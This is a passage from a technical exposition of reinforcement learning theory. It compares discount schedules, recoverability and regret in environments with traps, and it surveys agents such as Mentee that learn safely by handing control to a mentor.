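Geometric discounting satisfies all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Since the horizon never grows, a delay of fixed length removes the same share of value at any age. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that needs ten steps to return from the wrong room, and receives no reward on the way, loses 9.6% of its value whether it is new or a million steps old. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though the room is not a trap in the ordinary sense. To be recoverable, the environment would have to let the robot return faster and faster as time goes on.

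The table shows how much of the remaining weight a delay of 459 steps uses up.

| Delay starts at step | Geometric, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | Weights $1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 2% | 0.0005% |

If the horizon grows without limit, every *weakly communicating* environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent cannot observe the state directly. An environment is weakly communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy, ignoring states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The weights $1/k^2$ make these environments recoverable but violate the theorem's third condition. The weights in the middle column satisfy both requirements.

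Without recoverability, an agent can have linear regret even if it knows the true environment and follows the best discounted policy. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and nothing afterwards, while another gives 0.5 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first door has a normalized discounted value of 0.65 and the second 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the first. By step 1,000, it has collected 490 less total reward than it would have through the second door.

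The converse of the theorem is false, as a two-armed bandit shows. One arm always gives reward 1 and the other 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret after a million steps is only 20. But under geometric discounting, its value is at least $1-\gamma$ below the optimum at each of those steps, so it is only weakly asymptotically optimal. Most people would be happy with this agent, which suggests that the stricter forms of asymptotic optimality demand too much here. If the discount weights are instead $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, a single bad pull matters less and less over time, so the same agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

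### Asking for help

Another way to make learning possible in an environment with traps is to let the agent ask an adviser. In HeavenHell, one answer from an adviser who knows the right action reduces the regret from $m$ to zero.

Mentee applies this idea to general computable environments. It hands control to its mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching, and otherwise maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the effective horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In the grid experiment, Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps. The guarantee is weak if the mentor performs poorly. Mentee explores safely if its mentor does, but it may still fall into a trap if it pursues reward based on a mistaken belief.

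Regret bounds are possible in narrower classes of environments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives one for an agent that can ask an adviser, when the true environment is one of finitely many Markov decision processes with finitely many states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) asked whether an agent that gets only one attempt, in a process with irreversible actions, could keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that it can, even with infinitely many states, provided the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. This result covers Markov decision processes, not all computable environments.
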